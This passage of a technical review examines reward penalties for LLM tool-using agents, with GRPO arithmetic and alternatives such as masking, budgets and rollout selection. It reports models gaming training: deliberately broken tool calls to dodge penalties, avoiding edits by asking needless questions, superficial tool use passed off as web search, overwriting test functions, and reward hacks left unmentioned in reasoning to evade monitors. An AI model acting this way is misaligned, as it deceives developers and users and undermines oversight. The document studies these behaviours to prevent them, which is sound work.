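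The swapping test measures whether the agent's verdict on the passages depends on their content, but not whether its answer does, so an agent could learn to judge passages accurately and still answer from memory.

### Penalties for unnecessary calls

Some developers penalize unnecessary tool calls as well as missing ones. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (Guo, Hong and colleagues, 2025) does both in training CodeVision, a set of agents that write code to rotate, flip, crop or otherwise process an image before answering a question about it. Guo and colleagues turned many of the training images sideways or upside down, or mirrored them, so they know which tools each question requires.

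If a question requires N tools, the agent earns 1/N for the first correct use of each. For crops, the reward depends on how much the selected region overlaps the correct one, and the agent gets credit for each improvement on its best attempt so far. It earns a bonus for making exactly the required calls in the right order.

Without penalties to offset these rewards, the agents learned to exploit them. An agent could guarantee the reward for the right rotation by trying all three. In one example, the agent rotated a sideways image upright on its first turn, then kept applying orientation tools, spoiled the image and answered incorrectly. Guo and colleagues also saw agents adjust a crop for tiny gains in overlap long after finding the answer.

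They therefore deduct 0.5 for each of three faults:

- The agent uses more than N + 1 turns with tool calls.
- It answers correctly, but its crop barely overlaps the relevant region.
- It rotates or flips an image that needs no tools.

The spare turn allows for one mistake. But each fault is penalized only once, so an agent that has exceeded the turn limit receives no further penalty for taking more turns.

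Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without these terms. The V* benchmark has questions about small details in large, upright images. MVToolBench has questions about tiny text in rotated or mirrored images, so it requires at least two tools.

| Training | V* | MVToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 74.6% | 18.1% |
| All terms | 83.7% | 60.1% |
| Without the tool rewards | 78.5% | 50.7% |
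| Without the penalties | 71.2% | 55.9% |

The tool rewards mattered more on MVToolBench, where the agent needs tools. On V*, the penalties mattered more, and the agent trained with tool rewards but no penalties did worse than the untrained model. Guo and colleagues removed all three penalties at once, so it is unclear which of them prevented this drop.

CodeVision can both encourage and discourage tool use because it has information about what each question requires. A developer without that information might combine a flat no-tool penalty c with a penalty k for every call. The first call then adds c − k to the reward, and each later call subtracts k. With c = 0.2, k = 0.05 and rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the first call is worthwhile unless it lowers the success rate by more than 15 percentage points, while a second is worthwhile only if it raises the success rate by more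 than 5 points. These penalties favour exactly one call on most tasks, including those that need none and many that would benefit from several.

Making the two terms nearly equal does not solve the problem under GRPO, because a small change in either weight can switch training from strongly discouraging direct answers to strongly encouraging them. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are correct, and seven make one call while one makes none. If c is 0.06 and k is 0.05, the rollout without a call scores 0.01 less than the others, and its advantage is −2.65. If c is 0.04 instead, it scores 0.01 more, and its advantage is +2.65.

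Guo and colleagues also have a method for optional tools, such as increasing the contrast, whose usefulness they do not know in advance. They sample eight rollouts per question and compare the success rates with and without the tool. If the rate is higher with the tool, and at most one rollout without it succeeded, each successful rollout with the tool earns a bonus of 0.2 times the difference in rates. For example, if two of three rollouts with the tool succeed and one of five without it does, the difference is 0.67 − 0.20 = 0.47 and the bonus is about 0.09.

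With only eight rollouts in a group, the rule can easily give a bonus by chance. Suppose four of them use a tool that has no effect, and the agent succeeds 15% of the time either way. The rule would still give a bonus in about 29% of groups. Because it never deducts anything when the rollouts with the tool do worse, these errors don't cancel out, and on average the agent is rewarded for using tools that do nothing.

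Guo and colleagues report that their agents began using many operations that the training questions never required, including sharpening, blurring and darkening the image. They regard these as useful discoveries, citing a steady rise in the reward for correct answers that used an extra tool. That reward would also rise if the agents used harmless extra operations on questions they could already answer.

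## How models avoid a penalty without doing the task better

A penalty lowers the reward for whatever its detector flags, so training favours any behaviour the detector misses. Doing the task better is one such behaviour, but others are often easier to learn. An agent can get its rollout excluded from training, avoid the step that might lower its reward, perform a rewarded action only superficially, or stop writing what the detector flags.

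Developers have reported all four. Only one incident, involving broken tool calls in Cursor's coding agent, directly concerns a penalty discussed so far, and it happened because there was no penalty. The other cases involve different reward terms that create similar incentives.

### Leaving the scored sample

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, partly on real use. The company serves a version of the model to users, turns their reactions into rewards and updates the weights. The training pipeline originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to deliberately make invalid tool calls on tasks it would probably fail, which let it avoid a negative reward.

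A discarded rollout earns no reward, but it also produces no update, as if its advantage were zero. This can be better than the average advantage of a real attempt. Suppose the baseline is the average reward over all tasks, 0.6, and the agent completes a difficult database migration 20% of the time. A success has an advantage of +0.4 and a failure −0.6, so a real attempt averages 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.6 = −0.40. Training therefore makes real attempts at such tasks less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible outputs must sum to 1, other outputs become more likely, including broken calls. Broken calls can therefore become more common without ever being rewarded and without the model planning to deceive anyone.

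This example assumes one baseline for all tasks. Jackson and colleagues do not describe their baseline, but a shared one is plausible for live use, where a request normally gets one response and there is no group to compare it with. GRPO's baseline is the average reward for the same prompt. Honest attempts at a hard task therefore have an average advantage of zero, and breaking calls on the whole task brings no benefit.

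GRPO gives the agent an incentive to abandon rollouts that have started badly. Suppose half of the attempts to fix a bug start in the right file and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half start in the wrong file and succeed 10% of the time. The overall success rate is 45%. If the agent breaks a tool call whenever it has started in the wrong file, a developer who looks only at the scored rollouts will see the success rate rise to 80%, even though the share of all attempts that fix the bug has fallen to 40%.

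Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores 0, the same as a failed attempt, its advantage in the migration example is −0.6. The honest attempt averages −0.40, so attempting the task is better as long as there is any chance of success.

This is a good argument for penalizing malformed calls, but only enough that an attempt ending in one scores no better than an honest failure. It doesn't justify a penalty when the agent corrects a malformed call and solves the task, or when a well-formed call returns an error. Penalizing execution errors can even restore the incentive to end an attempt with a malformed call. If an honest failure includes four execution errors penalized at 0.05 each, it scores −0.2, while an agent that stops after a malformed first call, with a penalty of 0.1, scores −0.1.

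The overlong filtering that Shang and colleagues tried has the same weakness. Discarding rollouts is safe only for faults that the agent cannot cause, such as a power failure in the data centre. An agent can fill a disk, so a full disk is not such a fault, though it may look like one.

Jackson and colleagues do not report the rate of broken calls before or after the fix, or break it down by task difficulty. They argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training, because real users are less forgiving than a benchmark. In this case, users could not correct the model, because the pipeline discarded the examples that would have reflected their complaints.

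### Declining the risky step

Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from its edits to users' code, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits fell steeply.

This behaviour is harder to correct than a broken call because a question is sometimes the right response. Cursor wants its agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward function meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, no matter how rarely the agent edited.

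Jackson and colleagues do not explain the quirk. A baseline averaged only over responses with edits would have this effect. Suppose the agent makes five kinds of edit, which users keep 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. The average is 70%, so training discourages the two kinds below it, and the agent asks questions instead. The average for the remaining three is 80%, so training then discourages the 70% kind. Once that kind has gone, the average is 85%, and the 80% kind is next. The agent ends up making only the safest edits. If questions earned a fixed reward and were included in the average, the agent would stop dropping kinds of edit at the point where an edit is worth as much as a question.

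Cursor noticed the decline by monitoring how often the agent made edits, then changed the reward function to stabilize the editing rate. The company does not describe the change or estimate how many of the questions were unnecessary. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.4 Thinking* tracks a similar behaviour, "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", which OpenAI had earlier reported in GPT-5.1 Thinking. The two behaviours may not share a cause, since a model may ask for confirmation for many reasons.

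Penalizing failed calls can similarly make an agent avoid complex calls. Li and colleagues suspected this when their model in ToRL wrote overly simple code. An agent may also make fewer calls when every call earns a bonus. In *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to score each tool call between 0 and 1. A call counted as good only if it was necessary and well written. For search tasks, they trained a 3-billion-parameter scoring model on 10,000 rollouts labelled by DeepSeek-R1.

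No score is negative, so another search can never lower the raw total, but agents made fewer calls when the training code normalized all the call scores in a group together. Ma, Yang and colleagues explain that mistakes build up over a rollout, so later calls tend to score lower. Suppose the first, second and third searches in a group score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Their mean is 0.7 and their standard deviation is 0.16, so normalization turns the scores into +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The third search adds 0.5 to the raw total but subtracts 1.22 from the normalized total. A rollout that stops after two searches therefore scores higher, whether or not it has found the answer.

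The paper's solution is to normalize each turn separately. A third search is then compared only with other third searches, so it has no built-in disadvantage. With this change, the agent made 2.72 searches per question instead of 2.36, averaged over seven sets of questions, and accuracy was 42.5% instead of 41.2%.

These results fit the explanation but don't prove that the agent was skipping useful searches. Joint normalization reduced the number of searches by about 0.5 on the three sets of mostly single-fact questions, but by only about 0.2 on the four sets that require combining facts. The reduction was larger where one search is more likely to be enough, so some of the missing searches may have been unnecessary. The comparison reports accuracy only as an average, so it does not show whether the agent lost accuracy on the questions where it searched less. The search counts are also labeled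 PPO, although the paper uses them as evidence about GRPO.

### Performing the rewarded action

When a reward depends only on whether a tool call is made, a trivial call gets the same reward as a useful one. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 had learned to use its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The company attributes this to a training bug that "inadvertently rewarded superficial web-tool use", according to a passage from its page on production evaluations quoted in a forum comment by Jayjader. OpenAI called the behaviour "calculator hacking", and it made up most of the deceptive behaviour the company found in GPT-5.1 after release.

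OpenAI did not intend to reward these calls, and the account does not mention a penalty for not using tools. But a bonus for any call creates the same incentive as such a penalty. Using the browser for calculations resembles the dummy calls described earlier, but is more harmful because users may believe that the answer rests on a web search. The agents in Proof-of-Use also made calls for show.

The quoted passage does not give the size of the accidental reward or say how the habit affected the accuracy of answers. The behaviour was still present in GPT-5.4, where Williams, Sheahan and colleagues later found calculator hacking in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). Their measurements do not establish whether GPT-5.4 inherited the habit or learned it again.

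That rate was about 21 times their forecast of 1.7. They make such forecasts by taking real conversations with an earlier model, having the new model write the next reply, and using a third model to label misbehaviour. In a retrospective test, an audit of such replies would have revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before its release. They attribute the poor forecast for GPT-5.4 mainly to differences between the test environment and the real one. With a perfect copy of the environment, their largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold.

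The missed forecast suggests that testing a tool bonus or penalty only in a simulated environment is risky, because an agent may use a simulated tool differently from a real one. The measured rate is also weak evidence about coding agents, because it comes from ChatGPT conversations and excludes Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and use through the company's API.

The experiments with the tool-call reward model provide a more controlled example. In one comparison, Ma, Yang and colleagues used PPO to train search agents with one of three rewards, given for well-written calls, for necessary calls, or for calls that were both.

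| What the call reward requires | Searches per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Well-written call | 3.96 | 31.1% |
| Necessary call | 2.82 | 32.3% |
| Both | 2.75 | 34.9% |

The agent rewarded only for well-written calls averaged between 3.93 and 3.99 searches in each of the seven question sets, so it hardly adjusted to what a question needed. With both requirements, the averages ranged from 2.37 to 3.35. An agent with no call reward reached 32.8%, so rewarding well-written but possibly pointless calls was worse than rewarding none.

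Even a reward that checks whether each call is necessary can lower accuracy if its weight is too high. When Ma, Yang and colleagues raised the weight of the combined reward from 0.05 to 0.3, accuracy fell from 34.9% to 30.6%.

An agent could also avoid a repetition penalty through superficial changes. If the detector flags only identical calls, adding a comment to a program or changing one word of a search query makes the call count as new. Gumaan's small model did not get around the decoder block this way, but it was not trained against the block, so it had no chance to learn to do so. A model trained with a repetition penalty can learn this, because rollouts that happen to vary the wording lose less reward.

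### Silence in the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of cheating. If a penalty depends on this text, the agent can avoid the penalty by changing what it writes without changing its actions.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small existing training run, not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when the reward depends on a model's written reasoning. During training, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of reward hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

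If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The model would still have mentioned most of its hacks, but in fewer words. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have seen a 61% improvement even though the number of hacks had risen.

A model can avoid a penalty for mentioning a shortcut by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. Suppose passing the tests earns a reward of 1, the shortcut raises the chance of passing from 0.5 to 0.8, and a grader deducts 0.4 whenever the reasoning mentions it. The expected reward is then 0.5 for honest work, 0.4 for a shortcut the model mentions and 0.8 for one it doesn't. The penalty makes the mentioned shortcut worse than honest work, as the developer intended, but the unmentioned shortcut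 still earns the most.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. The model kept mentioning hacking at a roughly constant rate in that run, which is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused it to stop doing so in the other run. It is weaker evidence that this pressure caused more hacking, because the outcome reward favours successful shortcuts in any run, and the quoted passage does not include how often the model took them in the comparison run.

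OpenAI accidentally graded models' chain of thought (CoT), their written reasoning, during training. It later concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially reduced how well developers can monitor the affected models. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reviewer mostly accepts this conclusion and estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes 80% of the extra concern that the incident would otherwise have raised.

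The two companies' findings need not conflict. The effect probably depends on how often the reasoning affects the grader's score and on what the grader penalizes. Penalizing any mention of a shortcut gives the model a direct incentive to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, while grading overall response quality may not. *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, also found that adding a reasoning monitor to the reward could produce more capable and better-aligned agents when optimization was light.

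Developers also struggle to rule out silence afterwards, because they would normally look for evidence in the reasoning itself. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* raises this concern about similar incidents at Anthropic. Misleading reasoning could hide how a model games its training, or make deliberate misbehaviour look like a mistake. If developers then use that model's reasoning to start training a successor, the successor could inherit the habit.

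None of these incidents involved a penalty for repetition, failed calls or missing tool use, so they are only indirect evidence about such penalties. They are most relevant to repetition penalties that apply to everything the agent writes, including its reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties among the reasons that reasoning may become harder to monitor, because they encourage models to compress it. Under a repetition penalty, an agent that runs into the same error three times might similarly mention it only once, which would make its reasoning a less complete record of what happened. If the developer is concerned about repeated actions, the detector can compare tool calls and ignore the reasoning.

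## Alternatives to a fixed penalty

Developers can discourage loops, failed tool calls and needless searches without deducting a fixed amount of reward for each one. They can add the deducted reward back, apply the deduction only to successful rollouts, drop it partway through training, train on rollouts with fewer faults, or prevent the fault. Only some of these methods leave the best policy for the task unchanged.

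### A potential for length

The repetition penalty with a refund needed only a count of past repeats. Other potentials need a forecast, such as how much the model still has to write. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, train a model called LenVM to make this forecast at every token. For an answer with l tokens still to come, its training target is:

−(1 − γ^l)

The target is close to −1 far from the end of the answer and rises towards 0 as the answer finishes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues propose using LenVM's forecast as a potential for reward shaping. To keep the invariance guarantee, they set the potential to zero at the end of the answer, use the same discount in the shaping term as in the return, and freeze LenVM while the main model trains.

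Suppose γ = 0.999 and the first token commits the model to either 100 or 1,000 further tokens, with equal probability. If LenVM's forecasts are exact, the shaping terms are:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| First token | +0.269 | −0.267 |
| Each later token | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Total with discounting | 0.364 | 0.364 |
| Total without discounting | 0.369 | 0.733 |

The long answer loses reward on its first token and regains the same amount over the next 1,000, so its length does not change its total reward. Because the loss falls on the first token, a learner that evaluates tokens separately still gets an immediate signal about which token made the answer longer.

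GRPO code often adds up the terms without discounting. As the last row shows, the length potential then has the unwanted effect of rewarding long answers. Removing γ from the shaping term as well would make the totals equal again, but the term would then have no effect in plain GRPO.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues did not train a model with this shaping term, so there is no evidence yet that it speeds up learning. They did show that the forecasts are informative. From the prompt alone, their largest LenVM predicted answer length with an average relative error of 9.8% for mathematics and 14.9% for programming.

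LenVM can also control length without any penalty in training. While the main model writes, LenVM raises the probability of tokens that it predicts will lead to shorter answers. On AIME 2025, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 60.0% of problems with an average of 6,595 tokens. A version trained with a length penalty solved 51.3% with 5,599 tokens, while the original model steered by LenVM solved 54.2% with 5,611. The gap between the two shorter versions is less than one problem out of 30, so it does not establish that steering is more accurate. An operator can adjust or switch off the steering at any time, but using it requires running a second model.

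### An invariance claim that fails

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, reward models for well-organized reasoning that avoids redundant steps. An 8-billion-parameter model gives each piece of reasoning a quality score t, and the reward is:

r = v·(1 − α + α·σ(t))

Here v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and σ converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, a correct answer earns between 0.8 and 1, depending on its quality score.

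Zhang, Li and colleagues state a theorem that this reward preserves the set of optimal policies. Their proof treats the quality score as a potential and adds up its changes over the answer. The intermediate potentials cancel, leaving the final one, which is the quality bonus the model receives. The guarantee requires the final potential to be zero, which would remove the bonus. The potential in the proof also depends on whether the final answer will be correct, which a half-finished answer does not determine.

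This reward can change which policy is best. Suppose one way of reasoning is right 80% of the time with a converted quality score of 0.2, and another is right 75% of the time with a score of 0.9. The first has an average reward of 0.80 × 0.84 = 0.67 and the second 0.75 × 0.98 = 0.74, so the less accurate method is better under this reward. If the model could solve every problem with certainty, the best answer would always be correct, but many correct answers would no longer be optimal because others had higher quality scores.

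The reward nevertheless improved accuracy. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained three models with and without the quality score, and average accuracy with it was 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points higher on science and general reasoning tests and 2.0 to 3.8 points higher on mathematics. These gains must come from the part of the reward that breaks the guarantee, since a shaping term that meets the guarantee has no effect in plain GRPO.

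The gains probably arise because the quality score helps predict which answers are correct, even though the scoring model was trained only on correct ones. When Zhang, Li and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each AIME 2024 problem and picked the one with the highest score, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 44.7% to 64.0%. A count of repeated phrases or failed calls may not predict success nearly as well.

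### Penalties only for successful rollouts

Another way to reduce harm is to deduct reward only for calls that a successful rollout could have done without. The method in *Learning When Not to Act*, called EAPO, estimates this number from the group. It samples 16 rollouts per question, forbids tools in at least two of them, and finds the correct rollout with the fewest calls. It then multiplies each rollout's reward by:

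d + (1 − d)·exp(−(c − c_min))

Here c is the number of calls in the rollout, c_min is the fewest calls in any correct rollout, and d is the share of the group's rollouts that failed. The table shows the reward for a correct rollout with two calls, starting from a reward of 1.

| Correct rollouts out of 16 | Fewest calls in a correct rollout | Reward for a correct rollout with two calls |
|---|---|---|
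| 12 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.00 |

The deduction is large when the model can usually solve the question and a tool-free attempt has succeeded. It is small when success is rare, and zero when no correct rollout used fewer calls.

*LightSearcher* (Lan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar rule to search agents, but compares the number of searches in each rollout with the fewest in any correct answer to the same question so far in training. A fully correct answer scores 1 if it matches this minimum, 0.74 with one more search and 0.61 with two more. An answer below the accuracy threshold gets no bonus for using few searches.

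Like the deduction from correct answers described earlier, these rules do not reward giving up, and they add no signal when every rollout in a group earns 0. They can still change which policy is best, because an extra call reduces the reward for each success. Suppose an agent answers 50% of questions correctly with the fewest searches and 65% with one more. Under LightSearcher's rule, the extra search lowers its average reward from 0.50 to 0.65 × 0.74 = 0.48. The search would have to raise accuracy above 68% to increase the average reward.

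EAPO's formula shrinks positive rewards, but it also has the unintended effect of shrinking the −1 penalty for badly formatted rollouts. In the first row of the table, a badly formatted rollout scores −1 without calls but only −0.29 with three calls. A developer could prevent this by applying the multiplier only to positive rewards.

Both papers used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, to test a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without the rule. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match the reference answer.

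| Rule and training method | F1 without the rule | F1 with it | Calls without the rule | Calls with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAPO | 51.2 | 54.1 | 3.49 | 1.99 |
| LightSearcher's rule with plain GRPO | 51.3 | 49.3 | 2.16 | 1.03 |
| LightSearcher's rule with its full method | 54.5 | 54.1 | 2.06 | 1.62 |

All three comparisons show a large drop in tool calls, but only EAPO's accuracy rose. Adding LightSearcher's rule to plain GRPO also lowered the share of answers that a judge model accepted, from 63.1% to 58.1%. That share fell much less with the full LightSearcher method, which adds written advice from earlier rollouts and a worked example to the training prompts.

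LightSearcher keeps a permanent record of the fewest searches used in a correct answer to each question, which may explain part of the difference. Lan and colleagues sample 12 rollouts per question in each of ten passes through the data. If 12 of these 120 rollouts skip the search and each has a 5% chance of guessing correctly, there is a 46% chance that at least one lucky guess sets the record to zero. Every later search on that question then counts as unnecessary. EAPO finds a new minimum for each group and weakens the deduction on hard questions, so a lucky guess has less effect.

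EAPO did not teach the agent to skip tools on the easiest problems. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved 90.2% of GSM8K's school arithmetic problems without tools, yet the trained agent still averaged 1.01 tool calls per problem. The tool-free rollouts come from prompts that forbid tools, so the agent may have learned to obey that instruction without learning to skip tools when they are available.

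### Rewards for only part of training

A developer can also reward tool use early on and then train on the outcome alone. Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) do this in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, ToolsRL, trains an agent that can zoom, rotate, flip and draw on images. For the first 200 steps, the agent earns reward for using tools accurately, such as zooming in on the right object. For the next 200, it earns reward for correct answers, with no bonus for tools. Both stages also include a small reward for correct formatting.

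The first stage of ToolsRL tolerates imprecise calls if they are still useful. A crop that contains the whole target but covers four times its area would score 0.40 on a standard measure of overlap, but ToolsRL gives it 0.87 because including some background does much less harm than missing the target.

Dong, Sahin and colleagues compared this schedule with three other rewards on the same 7-billion-parameter model:

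| Reward in training | Rotated and mirrored documents | Shrunken infographics | Small details in photographs | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 62.6 | 60.2 | 41.9 | 70.6 |
| Correct answer, with a bonus if it used a tool | 71.1 | 62.5 | 44.1 | 68.3 |
| Correct answer and accurate tool use together | 58.1 | 55.7 | 41.4 | 70.5 |
| Accurate tool use first, then correct answer | 77.3 | 71.0 | 46.5 | 70.2 |

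Giving both rewards at once was no better than rewarding only the answer, and on documents and infographics it was worse. Dong, Sahin and colleagues report that the model trained with both rewards at once often fell back on reasoning in text. Separating the rewards into two stages helped most on images that were hard to read without correction and did not help on tables. The two-stage run may have had more total training than the others.

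Once the tool reward ends, the policy that earns the most reward is again the one that does the task best, but the agent may keep behavior it learned in the first stage. It made about three to five calls per question throughout the second stage, compared with about one for the agent trained only on answers. The outcome reward does not penalize needless calls, so the agent has little incentive to drop them.

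The test results suggest that some of these calls were unnecessary. About 30% of the test documents were already upright, yet the agent used at least two kinds of tool on 98.9% of documents. Nearly all its calls were zooms, rotations and flips, so it must have rotated or flipped many pages that needed no correction. The first stage had used only rotated or mirrored documents, because when upright ones were included, the agent learned to accept the original image without using its tools.

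Agents trained with SPEAR's fading bonus, described earlier, also used tools frequently after the bonus ended. A developer who wants the finished agent to make fewer calls therefore has to do more than end the bonus, such as penalizing each call in the second stage.

### Selecting rollouts instead of penalizing them

Shang and colleagues leave the reward at 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and reduce tool errors by choosing which rollouts to train on. For each problem, they generate 32 rollouts and keep 16. They keep a random half of the failures and half of the successes, favouring successes with few tool errors and clean formatting.

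Every successful rollout that is kept still earns a reward of 1, so a failed tool call can never make a correct rollout score below a wrong one, and a group in which every rollout succeeds produces no update. Keeping failed rollouts at random also prevents the exploit that Cursor's agent had used, because a broken call does not make a failed rollout more likely to be discarded.

Selecting for cleaner rollouts can still favour a less accurate strategy. Suppose 16 rollouts use complex programs, which succeed 10 times but always include an error, and another 16 use simple programs, which succeed 8 times without errors. Random selection of half the rollouts would keep about five successes and three failures from the complex programs, and four of each from the simple ones, so training would favour complex programs. If the method always took clean successes first, it would keep all eight simple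 successes and only one complex success, so training would favour simple programs. The effect is milder in the actual method, which selects at random with a preference for cleaner rollouts.

The selection rule also implicitly favors tool use, because it treats a rollout without calls as if half its calls had failed. It is therefore more likely to keep a correct answer with one error in three calls than a correct answer without tools. Shang and colleagues chose the value of one half to encourage tool use, which is reasonable for hard mathematics but would be a poor default for an agent that also answers simple questions.

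With plain GRPO, the share of failed calls in successful rollouts levelled off at about 15% for a 32-billion-parameter model and 10% for a 14-billion-parameter model, but with selection it kept falling. With selection, the smaller model was also more accurate on AIME 2024 and 2025 throughout training than with plain GRPO, and it wrote shorter responses. However, selection required twice as many rollouts per problem. Shang and colleagues did not compare it with a penalty, so their argument that selection carries less risk of reward hacking remains untested.

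One experiment compared penalizing rollouts that cheat with discarding them. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could pass by overwriting the function that tested its code. Without a countermeasure, the trained model cheated about 79% of the time. When a perfect detector flagged cheating, a penalty as large as the reward for a correct solution reduced it to about zero, and discarding the flagged rollouts reduced it to 0.9%. Both models solved at least as many problems as one trained without the loophole.

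When the researchers made the detector less accurate, penalties still prevented more cheating than discarding did, but they also did more harm to programming ability. This weakness matters for repetition and failed calls because the detectors described earlier often flag useful behaviour. With discarding, training continued to reward overwriting the test function, because some correct solutions also overwrote it and the detector did not flag them.

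### Preventing the fault

If a program can detect invalid actions in advance, it can prevent the agent from choosing them. This technique, called action masking, sets the probability of every invalid action to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. If the invalid actions had a combined probability of 30% before masking, each valid action becomes 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as likely.

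Masking invalid actions helps most when valid ones are rare. Suppose a task takes five actions and only a tenth of the options are valid at each step. An agent choosing at random would pick five valid actions in a row once in 100,000 attempts on average, so if invalid actions were only penalized, it would learn mostly from failures at first. A mask limits every attempt to valid actions, so the agent can start learning which of them solve the task.

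For language models, the equivalent is constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break the call syntax or name a tool that does not exist. It leaves the best policy for the task unchanged as long as it blocks only calls that could never help. The earlier ban on repeating failed calls can violate this condition, because a retry sometimes succeeds. A syntax mask also prevents the model from deliberately making a malformed call.

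The training code has to account for the mask. Suppose the model gives a closing bracket a probability of 20%, but the mask rules out every other token. The agent then always writes the bracket, but an update based on the unmasked probabilities raises or lowers the bracket's probability as if the agent had chosen it with a 20% chance. Calculating the probabilities with the mask applied fixes this, because a forced token then has a probability of 1 and receives no update. But the model also gets no training in writing that token unaided, so the finished agent may need the same mask when deployed.

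Another way to prevent malformed calls is to teach the syntax with examples before reinforcement learning begins. This leaves the reward unchanged and can make a large difference. Without its 10,000 examples, EAPO's F1 score on HotpotQA fell from 54.1 to 32.7, and its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 90.0% to 75.4%. Removing the deduction for unnecessary calls lowered F1 by only about 3 points and accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points.

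The examples need not teach the agent how to solve the task. Shang and colleagues used 165,000 examples of function calls, along with general instructions and conversations, but no demonstrations of long reasoning. After this preparation, their model scored 63.1% on a test of tool use but only 3.3% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning that did not penalize failed calls then raised the AIME score to 80.6%.

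A model trained by imitation can still produce malformed tool calls under the random sampling that reinforcement learning needs, as ParaVT's broken tags showed. A developer should measure the share of malformed calls at the sampling settings used in training before deciding that the model needs no further help. Changing the tasks can also prevent a problem. ParaVT varied the number of frames so that the agent sometimes needed its tool.

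### Budgets for real costs

When calls cost money or time, the developer may find it easier to name an acceptable average than to choose a penalty. Training can then aim for the highest success rate that keeps the average cost within this budget. The reward for each rollout is its outcome minus λ times its cost, and the program adjusts λ after every update:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(average cost − budget))

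The constant η controls how fast λ changes. Suppose the budget is four calls per task, the agent averages seven and η is 0.002. Then λ rises by 0.006 per update, so if it starts at zero, each call lowers the reward by 0.06 after ten updates. When the agent's average drops to three calls, λ falls by 0.002 per update. If the agent stays within the budget even without the penalty, λ returns to zero and the reward depends only on the outcome.

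Limiting the average number of tool calls per task deliberately changes the best policy from the most successful one overall to the most successful one within the budget. With an average budget of four calls, the agent can use twelve on a hard task and none on two easy ones, whereas a hard cap of four calls per task would cut off the hard task's rollout.

GRPO can interfere with the adjustment, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ when every rollout in a group succeeds. Removing the division avoids this. Zhang, Yang and colleagues suggest a related design for length. Separate models estimate the expected outcome and the expected length, and the developer adds the two resulting advantages with an adjustable weight on length.

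A budget is a poor substitute for a shaping term. For example, a limit of one failed call per task would still discourage useful experiments, because λ would keep rising until the agent stopped running them.

### Testing whether a penalty does harm

A developer can test part of the reasoning behind a penalty before training with it. The current model attempts each task in a set several times, and the detector counts the faults in every rollout. If picking the rollout with the fewest faults for each task yields no more correct answers than picking one at random, the fault count is a poor predictor of success. Reading a sample of flagged rollouts also shows how often the detector counts a useful retry or experiment as a fault.

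The main test of a penalty is to train the same starting model with and without it, using the same tasks and number of updates. Each version needs several runs with different random seeds, because identical set-ups can end up with different accuracy. The test set also has to be large. With 1,000 questions and a success rate near 50%, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points if their results are independent. Testing both models on the same questions usually reduces this error, but a 30-problem competition is still too small to reliably detect a loss of a few points.

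The developer should report task success separately from total reward. Suppose a successful task earns a reward of 1, and a penalty of 0.05 per failed call reduces failures from 2 to 0.5 per rollout while the success rate falls from 60% to 58%. The average total reward rises from 0.50 to 0.555, even though the agent solves fewer tasks. The success rate should cover every attempt, including those that time out or that the training program discards.

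The number of calls, the share that fail and the length of each rollout help explain a change in success rate. They are most informative when the developer measures them separately for easy and hard tasks, because an average over all tasks can hide that the agent has stopped attempting the hard ones.

| Change when the penalty is added | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fewer failures, similar number and complexity of calls, success steady or higher | The agent writes its calls more carefully |
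| Fewer failures, fewer or simpler calls, lower success on hard tasks | The agent avoids useful attempts |
| More calls, success unchanged | The agent calls tools without needing them |
| Shorter rollouts, lower success on hard tasks | The agent gives up early |
| Fewer flagged repeats, number of calls unchanged | The agent may be rewording the same calls |

The developer should then repeat the training with several penalty weights, such as 0, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2. If success falls steadily as the weight rises, the penalty is probably competing with the task. GRPO cancels the weight in groups where every attempt has the same outcome, and the share of such groups measures how often this happens. Because of this, a harmful penalty can give similar results at every weight above zero, so the developer needs the run at zero for comparison.

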